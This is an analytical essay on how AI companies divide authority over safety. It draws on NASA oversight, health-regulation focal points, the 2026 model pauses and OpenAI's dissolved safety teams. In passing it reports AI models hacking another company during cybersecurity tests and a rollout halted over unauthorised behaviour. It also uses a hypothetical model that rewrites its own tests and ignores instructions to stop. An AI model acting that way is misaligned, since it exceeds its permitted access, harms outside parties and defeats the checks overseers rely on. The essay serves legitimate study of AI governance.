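| SUBSAFE | Two bodies, one that sets the requirements and one that checks compliance, must agree before a programme manager can change a safety requirement | Relatively little exposure to budget pressure |
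| Aerospace Corporation | Follows each launch from design to countdown and confirms in writing that the vehicle is ready | Separate from the launch programme, with no schedule or cost targets |
| Proposed NASA authority | Sets standards, grants all waivers and checks that the shuttle is ready | Direct funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost |

These programmes had impressive records. Naval Reactors had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, counting each reactor's years of operation separately. Air Force launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation had a 2.9 per cent probability of failure, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. But the board chose these organisations because they were successful, and did not look for failed ones with the same structure. The two groups of launches may also differ in their rockets, budgets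 and payloads, so independent checks may explain only part of the gap.

The Navy programmes had other strengths. Naval Reactors rotates senior headquarters staff through field jobs, records the reason for every technical requirement and trains thousands of people on past accidents, including Challenger. Its leaders encourage minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, they expect management to examine it more critically. A lab that copied only the organisation chart would miss these habits, and we can't tell from the evidence how much each one contributed.

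NASA created independent engineering capacity after the accident, according to BTW Media, and flew again in July 2005. A group overseeing the return to flight judged that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. During the flight, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the shuttle's fuel tank, and NASA paused flights again to redesign it. An independent authority can insist that engineers deal with a known hazard, but they may still miss related ones.

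### Focal points who need permission to warn

NASA's engineers could at least write to their colleagues without asking permission, but some focal points need other people's approval before they can issue a warning.

Under the International Health Regulations, 196 countries have agreed on how to respond to the international spread of disease. The rules are also meant to avoid unnecessary interference with trade, as *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) explains. Each country must have a national focal point, an office rather than one person. It collects information from other parts of government and exchanges urgent messages with the World Health Organization (WHO). When a government concludes that an outbreak might become an international emergency, it must notify WHO through this office within 24 hours.

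In late 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021) sent questions to every focal point for *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*. They received 121 responses, 16 of them incomplete. About 93 per cent of respondents said they were mostly or entirely familiar with their duties, and 96 per cent said their office had the expertise to discuss an outbreak with WHO.

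The focal points for disease were less sure of getting information from the rest of government. Only 55 per cent thought that most or all of their colleagues in the relevant ministries and agencies knew how and when to involve them. Nearly 10 per cent had no access to the ministries and decision makers they needed. A focal point for disease depends on others much as one at an AI lab does. The first person to notice an outbreak may be a vet or a customs officer who has never heard of the office.

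Many also lacked the authority to pass on what they learned. More than 35 per cent said that officials elsewhere in government had to clear a notification before it went to WHO. Packer and colleagues asked focal points what affected how promptly they reported an event. Forty-one per cent named their lack of authority to notify WHO, and the same share named political difficulties. About 40 per cent were concerned about their country's image and 33 per cent about its tourism or trade. Officials responsible for tourism and trade have good reason to want a warning delayed, as does a manager with a launch date.

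Even so, 79 per cent strongly believed that their office could send urgent messages to WHO. Both findings can be true if respondents were thinking of different things, because an office can have a working e-mail account and still need a minister's permission to use it. A company that asks its focal points whether they can contact the chief executive should therefore also ask who has to approve the message.

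Reports were often slow. About 69 per cent of the offices said they usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28 per cent said they took 48 to 72 hours. Only 5 per cent said they had ever decided not to report a possible emergency. That figure may be too low, partly because respondents knew that WHO had helped with the survey. An office might also have answered "no" if another ministry had made the decision.

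Three official reviews of the regulations had already raised similar concerns. The first found signs that focal points were not yet a timely source of early information. After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, a later review found that many lacked authority, training and resources. Governments changed the rules in 2024. Each country must now also designate a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, *Exercise Crystal*, 2025). The focal point remains responsible for communicating with WHO.

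This addresses the right problem, at least in the Western Pacific. WHO has tested focal points there almost every year since 2008 by simulating an outbreak, and on average 99 per cent of them could be reached by e-mail. Getting several ministries to cooperate is harder. But the right to coordinate ministries is weaker than the right to overrule them. If another minister can still block a notification, the new authority may still have to wait for clearance, despite being more senior. The exercises that Goddard and colleagues analysed ended in 2024, so they can't show whether the change has helped.

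### A separate line, or the managers who control the work?

The evidence from NASA supports giving safety staff a budget and reporting line separate from the project they check. This makes it safer for them to object and lets them raise a warning without going through the person whose decision they are questioning.

Line managers decide how engineers build the product, how many people test it and when it ships, so they can remove a hazard that a separate department can only warn about. The Columbia investigation offers some support for this. The board found that NASA's system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence to affect the shuttle's design. Line managers may also take less care if they think a separate department is handling safety, as Pernell, Jung and Dobbin believe happened at banks with chief risk officers.

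The board proposed separating safety decisions from the schedule while keeping them close to the engineering. It pointed out that Naval Reactors makes the engineers who set the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than simply handing it to an outside oversight office. The equivalent at a lab would be a group of experienced model builders who write the tests a model must pass and decide on any exceptions, but whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch.

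Aviation regulators instead left the final decision with an accountable executive who also runs the business. The Columbia board worried about a similar combination of duties, because the shuttle's programme manager had to balance safety against cost and schedule. An airline's chief executive may be better placed to do this, since the executive controls the money and can change the schedule. The head of an AI lab formally has the same powers, but one who has already promised investors a release date may feel almost as constrained as the programme manager.

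A lab could also give its focal point a limited right to stop work. For example, she might be able to hold a release for three days, after which an executive would have to decide whether to proceed and explain the decision in writing. A mistaken hold would delay the release only briefly, and during the hold she could finish an investigation without first having to prove her case. She would still need to hear about the nine runs early enough, and some teams might tell her less once she had this right.

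The number of holds would be a poor measure of whether the arrangement was working. Aghion and Tirole note that subordinates may not bother to propose things they expect a boss to reject. If a year passed without a hold, managers might have been fixing faults before the focal point needed to step in, or she might have been as reluctant to speak as NASA's safety staff. The lab could find out more by sampling odd results from before each launch and checking who knew about them, when they told the focal point, and what she did next.

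## How do AI companies divide responsibility for safety today?

By December 2026, the big AI companies had organised their safety work in quite different ways. For the engineer with the nine odd runs, where she worked would determine which specialist she could call, who that specialist's boss was, whether anyone she reached could move the Wednesday launch, and how much of the work fell to her.

Anthropic publishes rules on who approves its risk assessments. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to determine because its disclosures about its latest reorganisation come mostly from a staff memo and a spokesperson's replies to journalists.

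### Safety staff and their bosses

At OpenAI, the engineer would probably first take a warning about a model's hacking ability to the research leader for cybersecurity. That leader and those for biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to a spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The safety teams report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety in July, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The warning would therefore go to Jain and then to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

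The Financial Times had reported that the domain leaders were senior staff inside existing teams, and TNW treats this as undisputed. Someone who works in a team that builds models but reports to the head of safety could have a specialist's knowledge of the model and some freedom from its deadline. But OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether the leaders have other duties, and safety and research have the same boss two levels above them.

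Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that integration would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics say a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. Both could be right about the nine runs. An integrated specialist might hear of them on Thursday and get the scoring rule changed the same day. But if the fix threatened the launch date, Glaese would have to weigh one of her own responsibilities against the other. ICAO's aviation manual warns of a similar conflict when a safety manager also runs the operation.

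Some odd results may not belong to any of the three domains. For example, a model that rewrites its own tests isn't attacking a computer network or designing a weapon, and it matters for self-improvement mainly if the company uses it to build later models. TNW argued that no single team at OpenAI now had the whole picture. Jain might have it, since all three leaders report to her, but only if she has people with time to combine their findings.

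Anthropic has given overall responsibility for safety to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the policy, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, oversees resource allocation, handles reports of breaches, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. The policy doesn't reserve any working hours for these duties.

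In October 2024, the post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. Both men were a kind of part-time focal point, though far more senior than the assistant programme officers who often had the role at the UN. A co-founder can get the chief executive's attention when he needs it, but he may have little time to examine nine test runs, and a chief science officer has an interest in the research going ahead.

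Subject experts at Anthropic assess the risks and draft the reports that the officer reviews. Before each release, a unit called the Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help cyberattackers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), which cites the documents for the company's stock-market listing. The scaling policy doesn't specify who manages these experts, so an outsider can't tell from it whether someone responsible for a launch writes their performance reviews.

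Google DeepMind relies partly on committees of senior people. Its *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews research, projects and collaborations against the company's published principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair it. A second council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads it. The company also has teams for technical safety, ethics, governance and security.

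These councils resemble the diversity task forces in Dobbin and Kalev's research, which did about as well as full-time staff. That is encouraging, but promoting more women did not usually require task force members to give up a product launch. Ibrahim and Legg may have to judge work that they are also responsible for delivering.

IBM's arrangement is the closest to the UN's. Its business units have AI ethics "focal points", the same term the UN uses, who are a first contact for colleagues and can refer difficult projects to a central ethics board. Microsoft combines a central Office of Responsible AI with champions in other parts of the company. The UN's experience suggests asking how senior the focal points and champions are and how many hours they have for the role.

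Much of IBM's business is selling technology and advice to other companies, so a focal point in a unit that serves banks may spend most of her time on how customers intend to use a system. That work requires different knowledge than deciding whether nine test runs reveal a flaw in a new model. Even if IBM's focal points do their job well, a frontier lab would still have to find out whether the role works for people who train models.

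Companies can also hire outsiders to do some testing, but their own staff still have to supervise it. In August, Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test run by the start-up Irregular, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave the model internet access. Whichever company made the mistake, someone needed the knowledge and time to check the set-up before the test began.

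### Who can stop a model?

Under Anthropic's policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and what it has done about them. Experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak arguments. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the draft and comments and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

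The policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The officer has a veto if both must consent, but is only an adviser if the chief executive can decide alone. The officer's separate duty to approve relevant decisions suggests that both must consent.

Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors and has no financial stake in the company, normally hear the result afterwards. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report when a decision to proceed depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. A company in a race will find that argument tempting, so it makes sense to require the consent of people further from the launch. However, somebody must first decide that the argument played a major role.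 Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets the approvals it needs before it proceeds.

Anthropic publishes the reports on a schedule, but model launches often don't follow it. A model released between reports needs a separate published risk analysis only if it is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed. A modest update that rewrites its own tests might therefore not need one. The officer would still have to approve relevant release decisions, but would have to know about the nine runs to consider them.

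Faster research also makes a fixed interval between reports less protective. METR, a non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-month report has to cover roughly as much progress as a yearly report would have before.

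Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could once cite a stronger rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

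Anthropic's current policy commits it to delays in two situations, both involving models that can largely automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, although the commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

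In other circumstances, a pause depends on judgement. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still stop development whenever it thought it should. Under the old rule, an officer could argue that the company had to wait because a protection was missing. Now the officer may also have to convince the chief executive that waiting is wise when a competitor might not wait.

The trust could only indirectly pressure a chief executive who ignored a serious warning. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors but can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If it objected to a release, it could replace directors, and the new board would then have to confront him. This is very unlikely to happen between Thursday and Wednesday. Still, the risk of losing the board's support later might make him more careful.

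The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, so both depend on its staff for technical information.

Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amodei and both of the officers named so far are among the co-founders, so the officer and the chief executive can check each other's judgement but are hardly independent of each other.

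Outside investors would find it hard to intervene. According to Sharma, shareholders who want to enforce the trust's terms in court need at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes, which they must have held for a year and must keep throughout the case. The trustees, the company and the founders' shareholding vehicle have separate enforcement rights. Sharma argues that boards should decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it, and that anyone who overrides it should record the reasons before the release.

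OpenAI also separates advice from the final decision. Under its April 2025 safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designated made the decision, and the board, which has its own safety committee, could reverse it. This resembles aviation, where the safety manager advises an accountable executive. OpenAI's arrangement works only if the advisory group hears about the problem, and the domain leaders may be the first to judge whether an odd result is worth reporting to the group.

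Google DeepMind describes its Responsibility and Safety Council as advising and working with research and product teams, but the description doesn't include a right to block their work. The council may not need that right, because one of its chairs is a chief operating officer who can use her own executive authority. But that authority belongs to her rather than the council, so a successor who cared less about safety could leave the council able only to advise.

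### A duty for every engineer

There is a serious argument for Elon Musk's position, which he gave in reply to critics, that safety was everyone's job at xAI, though he may have been making an excuse for having no safety department. Many of the choices that make a model safe or unsafe are small, such as how to word an instruction, which examples to use in training, and whether to repeat a test that gave a strange result. Suppose 40 engineers each make 20 such choices a day. Four specialists who spent ten minutes on each choice could check 192 of the 800 in an eight-hour day, even if they did nothing else, so the engineers would have to get the other 608 right without them.

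A separate safety department can also make managers less careful, as chief risk officers may have done at banks. TNW adds that central teams can become places where people file warnings without acting on them. If the launch manager has nobody to hand the nine runs to, he has to decide whether the model is fit to release. If he would also lose his bonus or his job over a serious fault, he has a good reason to give the engineer her three days.

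The argument is strongest when managers are penalized for the faults they overlook, but that is hard to arrange. A fault may come to light a year after the launch, when the manager has been promoted or has left, and it may be impossible to tell whether he was careless or unlucky. Missing the launch date, by contrast, has immediate and obvious consequences. This is the imbalance in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and telling managers that safety is their job doesn't remove it.

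A general duty also requires that staff can speak up without losing their jobs. If the former engineer who is suing xAI is right about why it fired him, the company made its staff responsible for safety without giving them the protection they needed to carry out that duty.

Anthropic's scaling policy gives ordinary staff several rights but few specific duties. They can report possible breaches, anonymously if they wish, and choose who receives the report. The choices must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't work under him. If the complaint is about the officer, it can go to a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect whoever made the report and update the board every quarter. In March, Anthropic announced that staff could also ask informally whether something might be a breach.

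This would help the engineer if her manager had ignored a required risk assessment. It would help less with the nine runs, because a strange result doesn't break any rule. She could raise it during the internal review of the next Risk Report, but that might be months away. Before Wednesday, she would still need a colleague with time to investigate and someone willing to move the date.

Engineers also need to know what their company believes about a model before they can notice that their own results contradict it. Anthropic shares its Risk Reports, with a few redactions, with all staff who have ordinary security clearance. Until July 2026, these staff were supposed to receive the full text. The company now promises it to a smaller group of at least 200 employees, because some of the information is very sensitive and the workforce is growing. There may be good security reasons for this change,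 but it means fewer people can spot a mistake in the most sensitive parts.

### Who decided on the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed important models in 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong." The delays show that both companies were sometimes willing to do so, but they show much less about who inside the companies could insist on a delay.

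In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company considered a critical level. TNW reported later that month that OpenAI had not said who made that decision. Safety staff may have invoked the safety framework, or the chief executive may have acted after reading their results. Both explanations fit the public facts, but they imply very different powers for the safety staff.

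On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The report suggests that the researchers' warning influenced the decision. KTVU doesn't name the researchers or the person who made the decision, so the researchers could have been safety specialists, ordinary model builders, or both.

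Anthropic kept its Mythos model back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article. It cites an October post in which Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the delay had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic made a significant sacrifice without a public campaign. The post shows that Amodei defended the decision afterwards, but not whether he was the first to propose it or had to be persuaded.

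On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical employees to work on safety, security and alignment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

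WPXI reports that "the company" has to be satisfied before training begins. It doesn't mention a board vote, the trust's consent or a recommendation from the Responsible Scaling Officer, though any of these may have happened. The scaling policy requires the officer to approve relevant development decisions but sets out no separate procedure for a voluntary pause. The news reports also don't make clear who will judge in January whether the work is finished.

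Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't check the delay, since Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. But it accepts that the company did delay something, because false statements in listing documents carry legal risks. According to the newsletter, those documents had already mentioned a recent decision to delay training a new base model by more than a month. Anthropic may therefore have settled on some version of the delay before the listing, several weeks before Amodei's announcement.

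Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Somebody will have to decide which projects qualify, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes that decision itself. An engineer who improves a model's ability to find faults in code could reasonably describe the work as either security or capabilities research. If her own manager decides, the rule will be weakest on the teams most eager to proceed.

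A pause that the chief executive wants is weak evidence that safety staff could impose one against his wishes. Suppose that, in a given situation, a lab with powerful safety staff would announce such a pause 90 per cent of the time, and a lab with powerless staff 70 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of lab were equally likely to begin with, the pause would raise the chance that the staff are powerful from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.6). Now suppose instead that the staff stopped a launch the chief executive openly supported, which would happen 50 per cent of the time at the first kind of lab and 5 per cent at the second. The chance would then rise from 50 per cent to 91 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.55). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it matters more who decided on a delay than how long it lasted.

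Commercial pressure matters too, though how much Anthropic faced in November is unclear. Mowshowitz calculated from the listing documents that the company had about $131 billion on hand, and the listing raised another $81 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay its bills during a six-week delay, although it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but some of the rise may have come from funds that had to buy the stock because an index provider was due to add it to its global indexes that day. Even so, investors did not punish Amodei for the delay. Safety staff would face a harder test if they asked for a delay just after a bad quarter, when a rival was about to release a better model.

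The table compares the arrangements and the recorded decisions at three frontier labs.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works on safety? | Safety teams, with leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement | Specialist teams, and a Responsible Scaling Officer who has usually had another senior job | Specialist teams, and two councils led by senior executives |
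| To whom do they report? | The head of safety, then the vice-president of research and safety | Experts send risk assessments to the chief executive and the officer; the policy doesn't specify their managers | The company's description of the councils doesn't specify the teams' managers |
| Who can stop a model? | The chief executive or a delegate, on an internal group's advice; the board can reverse the decision (2025 framework) | The chief executive and the officer; the board and the trust must also approve some Risk Reports | The councils advise; the description gives them no right to block work |
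| What is the role of ordinary engineers? | Researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before the company halted it | They can comment on Risk Reports and report breaches, with a promise of protection | They get advice from a council on the highest-impact work |
| Who decided on the 2026 pauses? | August: not disclosed. September: researchers objected, but reports don't name who decided | November: Amodei announced the delay, but reports attribute the decision only to the company | No pause among the cases above |

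## What happened when labs dissolved or merged their safety teams?

OpenAI reached its present structure after three years of creating, splitting and closing specialist safety teams. Most of these changes moved people out of a separate unit and into other teams, so they offer some evidence of what a lab gains and loses by doing this. The evidence is hard to interpret because several leaders left at about the same time, and most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, departing staff and the company itself.

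### Three teams in place of one

In July 2023, Dave Willner stepped down as OpenAI's head of trust and safety. The company stopped looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a news item based on reporting by The Information. Safety Systems was to work on releasing advanced models safely. Preparedness was to assess models for dangers, including nuclear threats (Roth, 2023, *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI*). Superalignment was to find ways to keep AI systems in line with human aims even if they became smarter than people.

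Safety Systems was the team most closely connected to OpenAI's upcoming products. Superalignment studied AI systems that did not exist yet, so it had no launch dates to meet and few countable results to show executives. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that this kind of work will lose out, and later events fit the prediction. OpenAI closed Superalignment within a year, and journalists reported the end of Preparedness in 2026, but Safety Systems still had its name and its own head that July. Three teams are too few to rule out other explanations, such as personal quarrels.

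### A fifth of the computing power

When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, it pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the team. AI safety research often involves training and testing models, so researchers who have time but no access to chips may get little done. Guaranteed computing power matters to such a team about as much as protected time does to a safety focal point.

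OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Later accounts often shorten this to 20 per cent of the company's computing power, which would be a larger promise if the total grew. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and 300 two years later, the team could claim 20 units under the original wording but 60 under the shorter version.

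The team apparently did not get even the smaller amount. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. The two accounts agree, though they may not be independent, since some of Kahn's sources could have been Leike's colleagues. The promise was also easy to break because it set no yearly amount, so OpenAI could refuse a request in any month and still intend to make up the difference later. The team closed after about ten months, long before the four years were up.

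To make a firmer promise, a lab could state how many chips the team would get each quarter and let somebody outside the research division check the records. It would also have to decide what happens when a product team urgently needs the same chips, because that is when keeping the promise requires giving something up.

### What became of the staff?

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI said it was integrating the team more deeply into its wider research. It gave almost the same reason for merging safety and research two years later.

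Merging a safety team into other teams keeps its expertise in the company only if the experts stay. By August 2024, about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained, according to Fortune (2024). These figures are an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who had become a critic of the company, but the loss was large even if he was off by several people.

Fortune also reported that some critics think AGI is still decades away and that a heavy focus on its risks leads to laws that stifle innovation. On that view, a company is right to move staff from speculative work to the faults of current models. This argument was easier to make in 2024 than after July 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI attacked another company.

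The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for very capable AI, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that month that part of the team's work would pass to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Brundage did not specify where the other team members would go. A team that assesses its employer's readiness will sometimes reach conclusions the employer does not want published. The article describes Brundage as one of several people at OpenAI who had problems over research they wanted to publish.

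By then, OpenAI had created another team, Mission Alignment, under Joshua Achiam. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the team on 25 September 2024, the day chief technical officer Mira Murati said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere. OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that they had new roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

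Mission Alignment bore only a limited resemblance to Superalignment, though TNW and Gizmodo both treat it as the successor. Platformer says that OpenAI created the team to promote its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Ropek quotes a more technical description, about keeping systems safe and aligned with human values. Under either description, seven people could not have replaced a research group that was supposed to get a fifth of the company's chips. Achiam became "chief futurist" and told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving.

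| Team | When it existed | What happened to its staff and work |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety division | Replaced in 2023 | Three new teams took its place |
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI said it was integrating the group into wider research; both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | Part of the work went to the chief economist; other staff moved elsewhere |
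| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | All seven employees moved to other roles; the leader left five months later |
| Preparedness | From October 2023; its end is disputed | Senior staff in existing teams lead the work on each type of risk |

Each of the first four changes came as the person in charge left or took another title. A team that closes when its leader leaves probably depended more on that person's standing with the chief executive than on any rule about what the company needed. UN agencies had a milder form of this problem when people changed jobs and the agencies lost track of who their gender focal points were.

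The teams also had little time to show results. Superalignment lasted about ten months and Mission Alignment about 16, whereas Dobbin and Kalev found that the effects of appointing diversity staff took about seven years to build up. Seven years is too strict a standard here because AI research moves faster than corporate promotion, but a safety team still needs months to learn how a lab trains its models and to earn the trust of the people who train them. The company has to start this work again each time it reorganises.

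### The merger of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff in early July 2026 that he was leaving. Zeff reported in WIRED that his departure followed a reorganisation putting the safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and head of alignment. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems.

The chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave staff a practical reason in a memo. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." This is a better argument than the usual praise of integration, because coordinating safety work gets harder as a company speeds up. A separate team can spend four weeks learning how a model works if the lab releases one every six months, but if the interval shrinks to six weeks, those four weeks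 take up most of it.

Chen may already have been in charge of safety before the merger. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a weak source that relays The Information, says that Altman had stopped directly overseeing the safety and security teams, and that safety then reported to Chen and security to Greg Brockman, the company's president. If this is right, the head of safety answered to the chief executive at the start of the year, to the chief research officer by the spring and to a vice-president by July. Each step moved the post closer to the people who build models and further from the chief executive, who could overrule all of them.

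The merger is weak evidence that OpenAI had turned against safety in particular. According to Ryan in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, the company also broke up its robotics team in November, sending the research staff to Chen and the applied staff to Brockman. OpenAI had concluded that its general models could handle robotics tasks without a separate structure, and Altman had been urging employees to drop "side quests". The company seems to prefer large groups organised around its main models. But the same reorganisation can weaken safety work while leaving robotics work untouched, because a robotics engineer usually shares a research group's goal of shipping a more capable model soon, whereas a safety specialist may have to argue against shipping it.

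Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) places them in a wave of departures that included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, shortly before an expected stock-market listing. One of its sources called the changes a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Whatever the reasons, OpenAI was replacing experienced safety managers while asking safety and research staff to learn a new way of working together. Axios cites a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were undergoing a "messy" reorganisation.

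### Is there still a Preparedness team?

The dispute over Preparedness began in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI called the changes a "streamlining" process. Other outlets repeated the report. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* stressed that the decision came days after the company disclosed the attack by its models.

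OpenAI then told TNW and ETV Bharat that it had not disbanded the team, and pointed to the research leaders who report to Jain. TNW admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article on 18 August.

The two sides disagree about whether the people at OpenAI who work on catastrophic risks still make up a team. Neither disputes that the work continues, with a different leader for each subject. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

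Both sides could be honest but mean different things by "team". A company might say a team exists because several people work on related problems under one head of safety, while a reporter might say it has ended because those people no longer share a manager, a budget or a weekly meeting. OpenAI's statement names the areas and the executive above them, but not a head of Preparedness. That fits the Financial Times' account slightly better, though a short press statement may have left the name out.

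Preparedness had not been especially stable before that. Aleksander Mądry, the professor who set it up, led it until OpenAI moved him to another research role in 2024, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and later gave up the role, and Scandinaro held it for about five months. A central team with at least three heads in under three years may have had a less complete view of the company's risks than its defenders suppose.

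Outsiders would learn more from knowing whether anyone still writes a single assessment covering all of a model's dangers than from the argument over the name. It would also help to know who sets priorities when the cyber and biology leaders both need the same staff or chips.

### Earlier warning or more leverage?

Chen's case for integration is about hearing of problems early, and his critics' case against it is about being able to act on them late. A merger could easily improve one and worsen the other. Let h be the chance that safety staff catch a fault early enough to fix it without moving the launch date. Let v be the chance that they can get the launch delayed for a fault they catch only later. If they catch every fault before release one way or the other, the chance that the lab deals with it in time is:

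h + (1 − h)v

Suppose a separate team has an h of 0.3, because it sees models late, and a v of 0.6, because its boss has no stake in the launch. It succeeds 72 per cent of the time. If a merger raises h to 0.6 and lowers v to 0.3, the success rate stays at 72 per cent. If h rises only to 0.5 and v still falls to 0.3, the rate drops to 65 per cent.

The average doesn't show how results differ by type of fault. A badly designed scoring rule is visible before training starts, and a specialist who sits with the researchers can point it out then. But some faults appear only in the last tests before a launch. For those, h is zero under either arrangement, and in this example the separate team succeeds 60 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the merged one. The engineer who found nine odd runs on a Thursday, with the launch set for Wednesday, was dealing with a fault of this kind.

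The formula also leaves out TNW's worry that no single team has the whole picture. Specialists in different teams may each see part of a danger and judge that part minor. For example, a cyber specialist might notice that a model can find weaknesses in software, while someone else notices that it ignores instructions to stop. Either finding might be tolerable alone, but a person who knew of both would be much more worried. A central team can put such findings together if people report them.

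### Who was supposed to notice?

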